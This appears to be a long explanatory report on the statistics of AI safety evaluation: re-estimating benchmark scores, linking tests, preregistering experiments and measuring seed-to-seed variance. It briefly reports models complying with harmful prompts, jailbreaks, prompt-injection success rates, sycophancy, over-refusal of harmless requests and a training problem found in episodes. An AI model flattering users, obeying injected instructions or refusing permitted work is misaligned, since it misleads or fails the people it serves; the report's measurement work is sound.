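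METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, the code that gives a model its tools and manages its turns. METR left out others because they were far behind the best models at release and were unlikely to affect the trend. Before two models, including an early GPT-4, were withdrawn, METR tested them on the new tasks with the old software.

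The re-estimated models had not changed, but some of their scores changed substantially on the new suite. The time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of the November 2023 version fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose 11%. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the old suite and about 61 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's new score with the March 2023 GPT-4's old one would have given a ratio of about 40, which is not correct for either suite.

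Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and less to the software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the time horizon also fell, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one, although the two estimates are based on slightly different sets of models.

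METR could separate the tasks from the software because it ran some models in all four combinations. These are its estimates, in minutes, for OpenAI's o3:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

This comparison changes the tasks and the software separately and together, with the model held fixed. The new tasks add 22 minutes under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect subtracts 16 minutes on the old tasks and adds 3 on the new ones. The intervals are as wide as 49 to 171 minutes, so the difference between the two estimates of each effect may be noise. However, METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria on the old tasks, which suggests that the scaffold suited them.

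The new suite gave more precise estimates for the strongest models. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But by May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the new suite. (It had also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March.) Developers who choose renewal have to keep renewing the test, and each time some of the earlier models will no longer be available to re-run.

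### Linking tests through the models they share

When an old model is gone, its score on the new test can sometimes be estimated. The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to AI with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

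C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far above that point, the curve flattens near 100% and the test is saturated. If the score is the share of independent items passed, estimating capability equally precisely takes about 25 times as many items for a model that scores 99% as for one that scores 50%.

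Models that took both tests connect the two. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both slopes are 1. Model B scores 90% on the old test and 50% on the new one. The formula puts B 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and level with the new test's, so the new test is 2.2 units harder. Model A took only the old test and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that test's difficulty. Model C took only the new test and also scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above the new test's difficulty and 3.2 above the old one's. Although A and C never took the same test, the formula predicts that C would have scored 96% on the old test and that A would score 23% on the new one.

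In practice the slopes are unknown too, so placing a new test requires at least two shared models, and checking whether the formula fits requires more. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 tests together using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They left out any model with scores on three tests or fewer.

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind much of that work, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 41 tests into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its position on the scale.

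Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's scale, covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Only a few shared tests and models connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic cautions that its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Most of the tests were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so its position on the scale was very uncertain. Linking results through shared tests and models cannot make up for this shortage of hard tests. Anthropic worried most about the choice of tests, because a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

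The method also assumes that one number describes each model, so a test that is harder for one model is harder for all of them. NAEP's acid-rain question violated this assumption when it became easier while science in general did not. Ho and colleagues call the assumption false but adopt it for simplicity. It works fairly well for capabilities. On tests with more than 25 scores, the fitted scale accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores on average. The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that companies train for different strengths.

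The assumption is weaker for safety, because safety training often targets particular failures. A developer who finds that a model gives bad advice about self-harm will train on conversations about self-harm. Test items about self-harm then become easier for the next model, while items about fraud may stay as hard as before. If the shared models came before that training, the link between the two tests will be based on a relation that no longer holds. Such changes can also be uneven. In OpenAI's results, gpt-5-main improved on illicit advice but got worse on threatening hate speech, and a single safety score cannot show both changes.

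Results that Anthropic published in July 2026 allow a rough check of the formula. Anthropic tested several models against prompt injections in coding and in a web browser. Without extra safeguards, 7.03% of coding attacks and 31.5% of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 0.31% and 0.93%. Suppose these two are the shared models, and Claude Mythos 5 had been run only on the coding test, where 0.45% of attacks succeeded. The formula predicts that about 1.5% of browser attacks would succeed against Mythos 5, but 29.7% did.

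The estimate was wrong by a factor of about 20, even though both tests measure the same kind of failure. Two shared models are a weak basis for a link, and part of the error may come from how the testers found the attacks. Still, a developer who wants to compare the safety of future models with that of today's would do better to keep today's models able to run than to rely on a link.

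## The case for and against preregistering safety experiments

Even if a developer freezes a test, or renews it and re-runs the old models, it can still report a gain that isn't there, because many choices remain open after the results come in. Suppose a team trains one model with some new safety data and one without, then gives both the same 440 requests. It can use any of three judges, count garbled answers as unsafe or leave them out, and report the unsafe rate over all the requests or only the most serious categories. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the result. If the new data did nothing, and each version independently had a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The real chance is lower because the versions all use the same answers and so overlap a great deal, but it is still above 5%. The team may not notice that it is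 searching for a version that shows an improvement.

Deciding when to stop collecting answers causes a similar problem. A team that checks for a significant difference after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as it finds one, will find a difference that isn't real about 14% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single check.

Preregistration removes these options by having the team publish its choices before it has any results, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. A plan doesn't fix a saturated or leaked test, so the team still has to decide whether to keep the test unchanged or renew it.

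### What a safety ablation would register

For an invented ablation that adds conversations about ethical dilemmas to a model's training, the plan might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Arms (the training variants to compare) | New conversations; the same amount of ordinary chat data |
| Training seeds | Five per arm, with no extra runs after the first results |
| Test version | The saved state of the test code and the list of 440 items |
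| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt, rule for unclear verdicts |
| Primary measure | Unsafe rate over all items, averaged across seeds |
| Exclusions | Re-run empty answers once, then count them as unsafe |
| No effect | 90% confidence interval for the difference within ±2 points |
| Pilot history | One earlier training run; three judge prompts tried on 50 items |

The entry for "no effect" needs the most thought, because when a difference isn't statistically significant, the training may have done nothing or the test may have been too small to detect its effect. An *equivalence test* helps to tell these apart. The researcher picks a margin, here 2 points, and concludes that the arms are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2 points.

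Suppose two models each give unsafe answers about 10% of the time. With 440 independent answers from each, the interval around the estimated difference is about plus or minus 3.3 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence even if the two measured rates are identical. Establishing it would take more than 1,200 answers per model, and still more to account for variation between training runs. A team that has to preregister its equivalence margin will discover this before it pays for the training.

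### Why held-out tests and shared code are not enough

Machine learning researchers already guard against fooling themselves by testing models on data kept out of training. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that this still leaves researchers too free to choose what to predict, which data to drop and how to score the predictions. Their example is a model that predicts how widely social media posts will spread. Its accuracy is close to 100% when it predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts, largely because few posts do. The same model specification on the same dataset explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. A researcher who tried both could report only the first result and present it as a success.

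Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two phases. Before training, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before opening the test data, the researcher adds details of the finished model, states whether anyone has already looked at the test data, and declares any changes to the original plan. This would suit a safety ablation, because the researcher can fix the primary measure in advance even when some training settings are hard to fix.

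Six PhD students tried the preregistration form, with 90 minutes each to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student kept to the registered way of filling in missing values even after deciding that another was better. Several would probably have tried two framings of the problem and kept the one that scored better if the form had not made them commit. But when interviewers asked what they would do if the test score was lower than expected, three of the six described going back to the test data and adjusting the model, which the form is meant to prevent. With six people and no comparison group, the trial can't show that registration improves results, but it does suggest that a form won't help much if researchers don't understand its purpose.

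*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) extends the argument to studies that treat AI models as participants, for example to see whether they share human biases. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but each new attempt costs money and takes months. Standard machine-learning tests are cheap to repeat, but the items and the scoring rule are fixed. Experiments on AI agents are cheap and leave almost everything open, including the wording of the prompt, the model version, how to handle refusals and how to turn an answer into a score. Many safety experiments are of this kind.

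Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen pull their estimates towards it. She tested nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 combinations. She scored each on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ran from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could pick a reasonable-looking subset and conclude that models anchor as people do, or that they don't anchor at all. Some of this spread must reflect real differences between models and between questions rather than the researcher's arbitrary choices, but selective reporting is possible in either case.

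Her template therefore requires exact prompts and model versions, the judge's prompt, the rules for excluding answers, and a history of pilot tests. It also allows plans that adapt, if the researcher writes the rule for changing them beforehand. For instance, a safety team could register that it will switch to a harder set of items if the untreated model is unsafe less than 2% of the time.

Machine-learning researchers often reply that they publish their code, so anyone can check the result. Vaccaro answers that published code lets others repeat the analysis the researcher chose to report, but doesn't show the prompts, models and scoring rules the researcher tried and abandoned.

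### Objections and replies

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the case against preregistration through a dialogue about research on language technology. Two invented philosophers debate the practice, with Zeny defending it and Socart attacking it. They mostly discuss a strict version in which reviewers must approve the plan before the experiment starts.

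Socart worries most about exploratory work. He cites a 2019 study of a multilingual language model, which transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structure. He doubts that the researchers could have listed in advance the comparisons that turned out to be interesting. Zeny replies that exploratory studies wouldn't have to register. Socart then predicts that registration would become prestigious, and that supervisors would steer students towards safe hypotheses to earn that prestige.

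Safety research could lose a lot if preregistration discourages exploration. Anthropic's staff found the login-screen problem in Mythos 5.1's training by reading episodes by hand, and no plan would have listed it. But a developer who says that a training change made a model safer is making a confirmatory claim, even if exploratory work led to it. The objection is therefore much stronger against registering all research than against registering claims of that kind.

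Part of the complaint about extra work, that reviewers would have to read every project twice, applies only to the strict version of preregistration. The version Hofman and colleagues propose needs a time stamp but no reviewers, and they suggest that saving the form in the project's code repository might be enough. Vaccaro discusses an objection from economists who run experiments on language models and see little point in registering one that anyone can repeat for a dollar in 30 seconds. She replies that when an experiment is this easy to repeat, it is also easy to search for a good result. In a training ablation, training is expensive enough that few teams will train fifty extra models to find a flattering one, but re-scoring saved answers with another judge costs very little, so the scoring plan is probably the part most worth registering.

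The objection that preregistration is weakly enforced is harder to answer. Socart imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates studying soldiers with brain injuries. Hippocrates has two hypotheses, looks at the soldiers, sees that only one fits, and registers that one. Zeny suggests registering before collecting any data. Socart replies that most language research reuses public datasets, so this rule would allow only one registered study per dataset.

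Training ablations are better suited to preregistration, since nobody can see a model's answers before the model exists. A small pilot run can still reveal the result, so Vaccaro asks for the pilot history, though she concedes that researchers can lie about it. When a company trains its models in private, outsiders also can't check whether it filed the plan before training finished.

It is unclear whether preregistration works in practice. Vaccaro cites research, much of it from psychology, in which preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than others, as one would expect if registration curbs selective reporting. But Hofman and colleagues note that researchers who register may already have been more careful, which could produce the same pattern.

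Socart also argues that preregistration can backfire. A researcher who has publicly predicted a result may feel pressure to find it, and a public plan lets people claim an idea without doing the work. Existing registries largely solve the second problem by letting researchers keep a time-stamped plan private until they publish.

Søgaard and colleagues propose preregistration only for confirmatory research where a false result would be harmful, such as work on legal or medical systems. Elsewhere, they think the field can tolerate mistakes, partly because other researchers quickly correct them. That reason doesn't apply to a company's claim about its own safety training, because outsiders can't repeat the training. Zeny raises the same point about very large language models, and Søgaard and colleagues accept that training such models should perhaps require registration.

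Even when everyone is honest, a registered analysis is only one of many reasonable analyses, and another might have given a different answer. Bell and Kampman (2021) point this out in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* and recommend running all the reasonable analyses. In a *specification curve*, the researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis for every combination, and plots the estimates in order of size. If nearly all the estimates agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choices in the list. Vaccaro recommends registering the list so that nobody can remove options from it afterwards.

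### Safety Under Scaffolding

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used a registered plan, an equivalence margin and a specification curve to test whether a model's safety scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. The study tested six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A set drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them.

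Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers. This should have produced 62,808 records. Gringras excluded 2,696, of which 2,000 came from the wrong version of Gemini, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

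Pooled across the benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. The drop under map-reduce was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1. With tens of thousands of answers, even the small drops under ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were statistically significant. But their 90% intervals lay within the registered margin of 2 points, so Gringras counts both scaffolds as equivalent to direct use.

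The pooled figures hide a good deal, however. These are the changes from direct use in percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall because a loss on bias roughly cancels gains on truthfulness and sycophancy. Only four of the 12 benchmark results meet the 2-point margin, and three of those are for ReAct. Averaging over models can also hide opposing changes. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4, while the average barely moved.

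Much of the drop in scores under map-reduce may come from how the scaffold handles the test. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the parts of a question almost never received the answer options. Gringras tested five models on 200 bias and truthfulness items, using a version that passed the options to those calls. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the drop for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

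This led him to test the answer format by itself. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, directly and through a scaffold that kept the whole question intact, for 4,400 records. On the safety items, the open-ended version scored 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 higher for truthfulness and 19.6 higher for sycophancy, but it scored 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 in open-ended form.

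Software read off the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points may partly reflect the change in scoring and don't show that the models behave more safely without answer options. Whatever the cause of the gaps, a developer who moved a sycophancy test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions between releases could report a gain of nearly 20 points without any change in training.

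### What the registration did and did not protect against

Gringras's plan contained a mistake. He had registered 500 items from a public Anthropic collection as a sycophancy test, but they came from its self-awareness section and included factual questions such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. Answers to such questions don't show whether a model is sycophantic. After collecting early data with these items, he filed an addendum that added 500 items from the collection's sycophancy section. He kept the original items as a control to test whether scaffolds impair a model's recall of facts, and found no significant loss.

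He chose the wrong items despite registering the study, but the registration left a record of the switch. The sycophancy results deserve a little less confidence than the others because he chose the replacement items after the study had begun. The main finding doesn't depend on them, since the drop under map-reduce would be about 9 points without the sycophancy items.

The plan also named a language model as the judge of refusals, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword classifier, which looks for phrases typical of a refusal. Gringras then returned to the registered judge and compared the two on five exploratory findings. The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, it flagged 39.3% of one set of intermediate answers as leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. Registration did not prevent this departure either, but it committed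 him to one scorer before he knew which would give the more striking results. Readers could therefore see the departure, and he had a fixed standard to return to.

Preregistration also kept a record of his failed predictions. He registered four predictions about particular benchmarks, and only the prediction that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy came true. He expected no scaffold to affect TruthfulQA scores, but TruthfulQA showed the largest loss in the study. Without a registered plan, an author could easily have claimed to have predicted that loss.

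Gringras had listed 29 choices for his specification curve and expected to run 1,000 to 2,000 combinations, but his main curve covers only 18. These come from three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. A broader exploratory curve has 384 combinations, 256 of which include map-reduce, and map-reduce significantly lowered safety in 233 of those. He also replaced the registered statistical model, added a sixth AI model and gave the scaffolds a lower cap on answer length than planned. The paper lists these departures in a table, but readers still have to judge how much each one matters.

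Neither the preregistered plan nor the specification curve could reveal faulty code. In a side comparison of commercial agent software, the scoring program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the letter of an answer. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers, and fixing it reduced the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. Every analysis in a specification curve uses the same underlying data, so an error in that data affects all of them.

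A registered study can lose its confirmatory status if the researcher departs from the plan. The plan for Gringras's follow-up experiment called for new items, but all 600 items he used had already appeared in the main study, and he did not run the registered tests. He reports the results as descriptive only.

### How common preregistration is now

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Workshops at machine-learning conferences in 2019, 2020 and 2021 tried to encourage it, mostly by having reviewers accept papers before the authors ran the experiments. Søgaard and colleagues had seen no resulting change in practice by 2023.

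In 2026, Gringras also preregistered another benchmark, *IatroBench*, which tests whether models leave out important medical information. All five models he could compare gave less information about the same clinical case when the question came from a patient rather than a physician. Both of his studies tested existing models in different situations, which a single researcher can afford to do. Preregistered experiments that train models with and without a safety intervention are harder to find. The protocol for the security analyzer described earlier comes close, because it specifies in advance what a change to the model's weights must beat.

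## How much safety scores vary between seeds and repeated runs

The invented plan in the previous section called for five training runs per arm. Whether five is enough depends on how much a safety score varies when a team repeats the training and changes only the random choices. Researchers seldom measure this because, as Fraser and colleagues note, most run each fine-tuning experiment only once due to the cost.

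### Answers, items and training runs

Chance affects a safety score in three ways. The model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, a different sample of test items would give a different rate, and a second training run would produce a different model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first prediction noise and the second data noise. The test items usually stand for a much larger set of requests that users might make, so data noise matters. A researcher who cares only about the particular prompts in the test can ignore it.

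Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the arithmetic for answers and items. If a test has n items and the model answers each one m times, the variance of its score is

(V + A/m) / n

V measures how much the model's true unsafe rate varies across items, and A is the average variance of a single answer to the same item. Adding items reduces both parts of the score's variance, while adding answers per item reduces only the part that comes from A. In Miller's example, item difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes A twice as large as V. A second answer to each item then cuts the variance by a third, and further answers can bring the total reduction to at most two-thirds.

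The formula assumes that the items are independent. Related items provide less information, and on a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the formula gives. He also advises against setting the temperature to zero just to remove answer noise. At temperature zero, a model that otherwise gives an unsafe answer to a prompt 40% of the time might always give the safe one, so the test would measure different behaviour.

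Miller's formula has no term for training runs. To add one, suppose a researcher trains k models with each of two methods, using independent runs, and gives every model the same test. The standard error of the difference between the two methods' average scores is roughly

SE = √(2σ²/k + W/n + 2A/(nmk))

Here σ is the *between-run standard deviation*, the spread in the true unsafe rates of models trained the same way. W measures how much the difference between the methods varies from item to item. (Each run also has its own weak spots, which add a term that shrinks as either n or k grows.) The first term, 2σ²/k, does not contain n, so adding test items does not change it.

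Suppose σ is 4 percentage points and the other terms are zero. With one run per method, the standard error is 4 × √2 = 5.7 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±11 points. With five runs per method, the standard error is 4 × √(2/5) = 2.5 points and the margin is about ±5. A margin of ±2 would take 31 runs per method.

The ±11.1 margin leaves out noise from the test items and answers. If one model from each method answers 440 items once, with unsafe rates near 20%, that noise widens the margin to about ±12.3. Using 4,400 items would reduce it to ±11.2, but no number of items would bring it below ±11.1.

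These margins use a normal approximation and assume the 4-point spread is known. A team that estimated the spread from its own ten runs would have a margin closer to ±6 than ±5.

### Repeated answers from one model

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The seeds controlled only the sampling of answers, and Larsen did not retrain any model. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

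Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. Many of these changes involved the partial label, so not all were switches between refusing and complying. On average, 24.9% of prompts changed label under the three-way scheme. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change an answer even at temperature zero, where a model should otherwise give the same answer every time. The judge also labeled identical answers inconsistently: Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature zero for 154 prompts, and the judge's labels were mixed for nine of those prompts.

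A team that wants to know whether a model will ever comply with a particular request needs to sample its answer several times. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers only 90.3% of the time.

The overall unsafe rate is much steadier than the labels on individual prompts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Even if each of the 17.8% of prompts that changed label under the stricter two-way scoring independently had a 50% chance of being labeled unsafe, they would add a standard error of only about 0.7 points to a rate measured over 876 prompts. Answer noise is also easy to reduce, because it only requires more answers from an existing model.

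### Repeated training runs

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. For each pairing of model and dataset, they repeated the training with five random seeds. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and they tested the model after each epoch. They also tested some models five times without retraining, and the fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than those of the original models.

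The extreme case mentioned earlier, with harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, was Llama after four epochs on Dolly. Five scores that span 9 points probably have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Some of that is answer noise, which has a standard error of at most 2 points at these rates with one answer to each of 440 items. Answer noise alone would typically spread five scores over no more than 4 or 5 points, so differences between the trained models probably account for a good part of the 9 points. But this was the widest of at least 20 such spreads, so the usual one is smaller.

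The study's main finding, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held in all four pairings regardless of seed. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one model might have reached a different conclusion.

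Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar spread in a much larger model, although they measured accuracy rather than safety. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes. Then they reran one recipe with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range was wider than any difference they had been trying to explain, so they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

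The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the runs nearly agree and the third is far below them, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. If so, margins of error based on a normal distribution will be misleading. Assuming the standard deviation is 4.4, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would require about 11 seeds per arm, and a 3.2-point effect would require about 40.

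The spread also depends on what the test measures. All three of their models almost always reasoned in Greek, but the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. Sellam and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested whether their 25 copies of BERT linked pronouns to occupations in a stereotyped way. Accuracy on the task barely changed between copies, at about 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation they used to measure gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A safety team therefore can't infer from stable accuracy scores that its unsafe rate is also stable.

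The experiment by Sellam and colleagues also shows that accounting for only one source of chance can make a difference look more certain than it is. To reduce the bias, they trained on text with swapped pronouns, either adding some at the end of training or using it from the start. Using it from the start gave a bias correlation about 0.06 lower on average. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they accounted only for variation between training runs, and 0.053 when they accounted only for the choice of test examples. With both included, it was 0.132, which is weak evidence of any difference.

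Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports a safety-training method meant to make a model's safety depend less on the template around a prompt. Across three training seeds on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the measure of template sensitivity was 23.8 ± 2.4 with standard training and 11.9 ± 1.0 with the new method. If those ranges are standard deviations, the gap is about eight times its standard error, so three seeds are plenty to detect it.

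### McNemar's test for two finished models

When two models answer the same prompts, a paired analysis compares them prompt by prompt. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of prompts. McNemar's test is a paired test for results with two outcomes, such as safe and unsafe.

Suppose an old model and a new model each answer the same 1,000 prompts once:

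| | New model safe | New model unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | 886 | 14 |
| Old model unsafe | 30 | 70 |

The unsafe rate has fallen from 10.0% to 8.4%. A paired test ignores the 956 prompts on which the models agree, because they don't favour either model. If the models were equally safe, either one would be equally likely to be the unsafe one on each of the other 44 prompts. Under that assumption, the exact version of the test gives a probability of about 0.02 for a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 in either direction. An unpaired comparison of the two rates would give a p-value of about 0.2, which is too high to detect the difference.

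OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the exact test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on the Production Benchmarks. The share of acceptable outputs fell from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content, and OpenAI marks both declines as statistically significant. The share for hate fell more than the share for sexual content, from 0.904 to 0.827, but is not marked as significant. A larger decline can fail to reach significance when a category has fewer prompts or when more prompts change in both directions, but the results table gives neither number. OpenAI calls the unmarked categories "comparable", meaning not significantly different, which is a much weaker claim than passing an equivalence test.

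In the invented example, the small p-value supports a claim about these two models but not about the training method, because the test treats both models as fixed. With this many prompts, a difference of about 1.3 points or more is statistically significant. If the standard deviation between runs were 4 points, two models trained by the same method would differ significantly about four times in five. Unsafe rates near 10% may well vary less than that, but even with a standard deviation of 1 point, the two models would differ significantly about 40% of the time. Using more prompts would make such false findings about the method more common, because the test would detect smaller differences between individual models.

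### What can stand in for repeating a large run

This problem predates language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues warned that changing only the random seed could substantially alter reinforcement learning results. Variation between runs also comes up in reanalyses of published reasoning gains.

The dispute is now mainly about the cost of repeating training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. Each took about 15,000 hours to train on an A100, a data-centre chip. Frontier models are far larger, and a developer who has just trained one is unlikely to repeat the training four more times to obtain an error bar.

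Fraser and colleagues argue that anyone claiming one safety method beats another still needs repeated runs. They ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more valuable than one run each of five models. Because fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cost them about $38 a run on Dolly and $17 on Alpaca, they repeated that training over several seeds only on Alpaca.

Teams that can't repeat the whole process have tried substitutes that need less compute. *SHARD* (2026), another safety-training paper, reports that retraining every model from several seeds was beyond its compute budget. It instead kept each trained model fixed and sampled answers to 50 prompts five times. The results hardly changed, but this measures only the variation from sampling answers, and the paper acknowledges that it does not replace retraining.

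Repeating only the late stages of training is a better substitute, and Chang and colleagues show roughly how much variation it misses. They started with 1-billion-parameter base models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse disguised harmful requests. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the later training for 19%. The intervals around these estimates are wide, and the one for the pretraining run extends from 16% to 59%.

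Among models that share the same data, more than 60% of the variance comes from pretraining. A single model's score estimated the average for its dataset with a standard error of 3.4 points, and averaging over three separately pretrained models reduced this to 2.0 points. Given these figures, a team that repeated only the later training would see a standard deviation of about 2.1 points and could mistake it for the full spread. Recording the seed does little to make the results reproducible. When Chang and colleagues pretrained a model again from its original seed, its prompt-by-prompt results were only slightly closer to the first model's than those of a run with a new seed.

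The missing pretraining variation matters less for a typical safety ablation. Both arms start from the same base model, so much of their shared variation cancels, as in the paired comparisons described earlier. This doesn't hold if the new method works better on some base models than on others. We can't tell how common that is from Chang and colleagues' variance figures, because all 150 models received the same safety training. Repeating the late stages supports a claim about the method on one base model, which is often all a developer needs. A paper that recommends the method for general use should report results on several base models.

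Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, takes even less compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last few checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between runs. The R² between the two kinds of noise, meaning the share of variation in one that the other accounts for, was 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. Heineman and colleagues therefore treat checkpoint noise as an alternative to seed noise.

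That makes checkpoints useful for finding unreliable tests before spending money on training. But a high R² doesn't mean the two kinds of noise are equal in size, so a developer can't simply use the checkpoint spread as σ. All the checkpoints from a run also share any error that comes from its seed, and averaging them won't remove it. Heineman and colleagues studied pretraining and tests of ability, so it is uncertain whether the relationship holds for safety training, where refusals may change quickly over a short run.

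The remaining option is to repeat the experiment on small models and assume that the large one behaves similarly. Heineman and colleagues checked how often this works for choosing pretraining data. They ranked 25 datasets using models with 150 million parameters, then compared that ranking with one from models with 1 billion. The rankings matched on 89% of pairs for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but on only 55% for SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. Because the reliability of small-scale results can vary this much between tests, a safety team would have to check how well they predict large-scale results on its own test.

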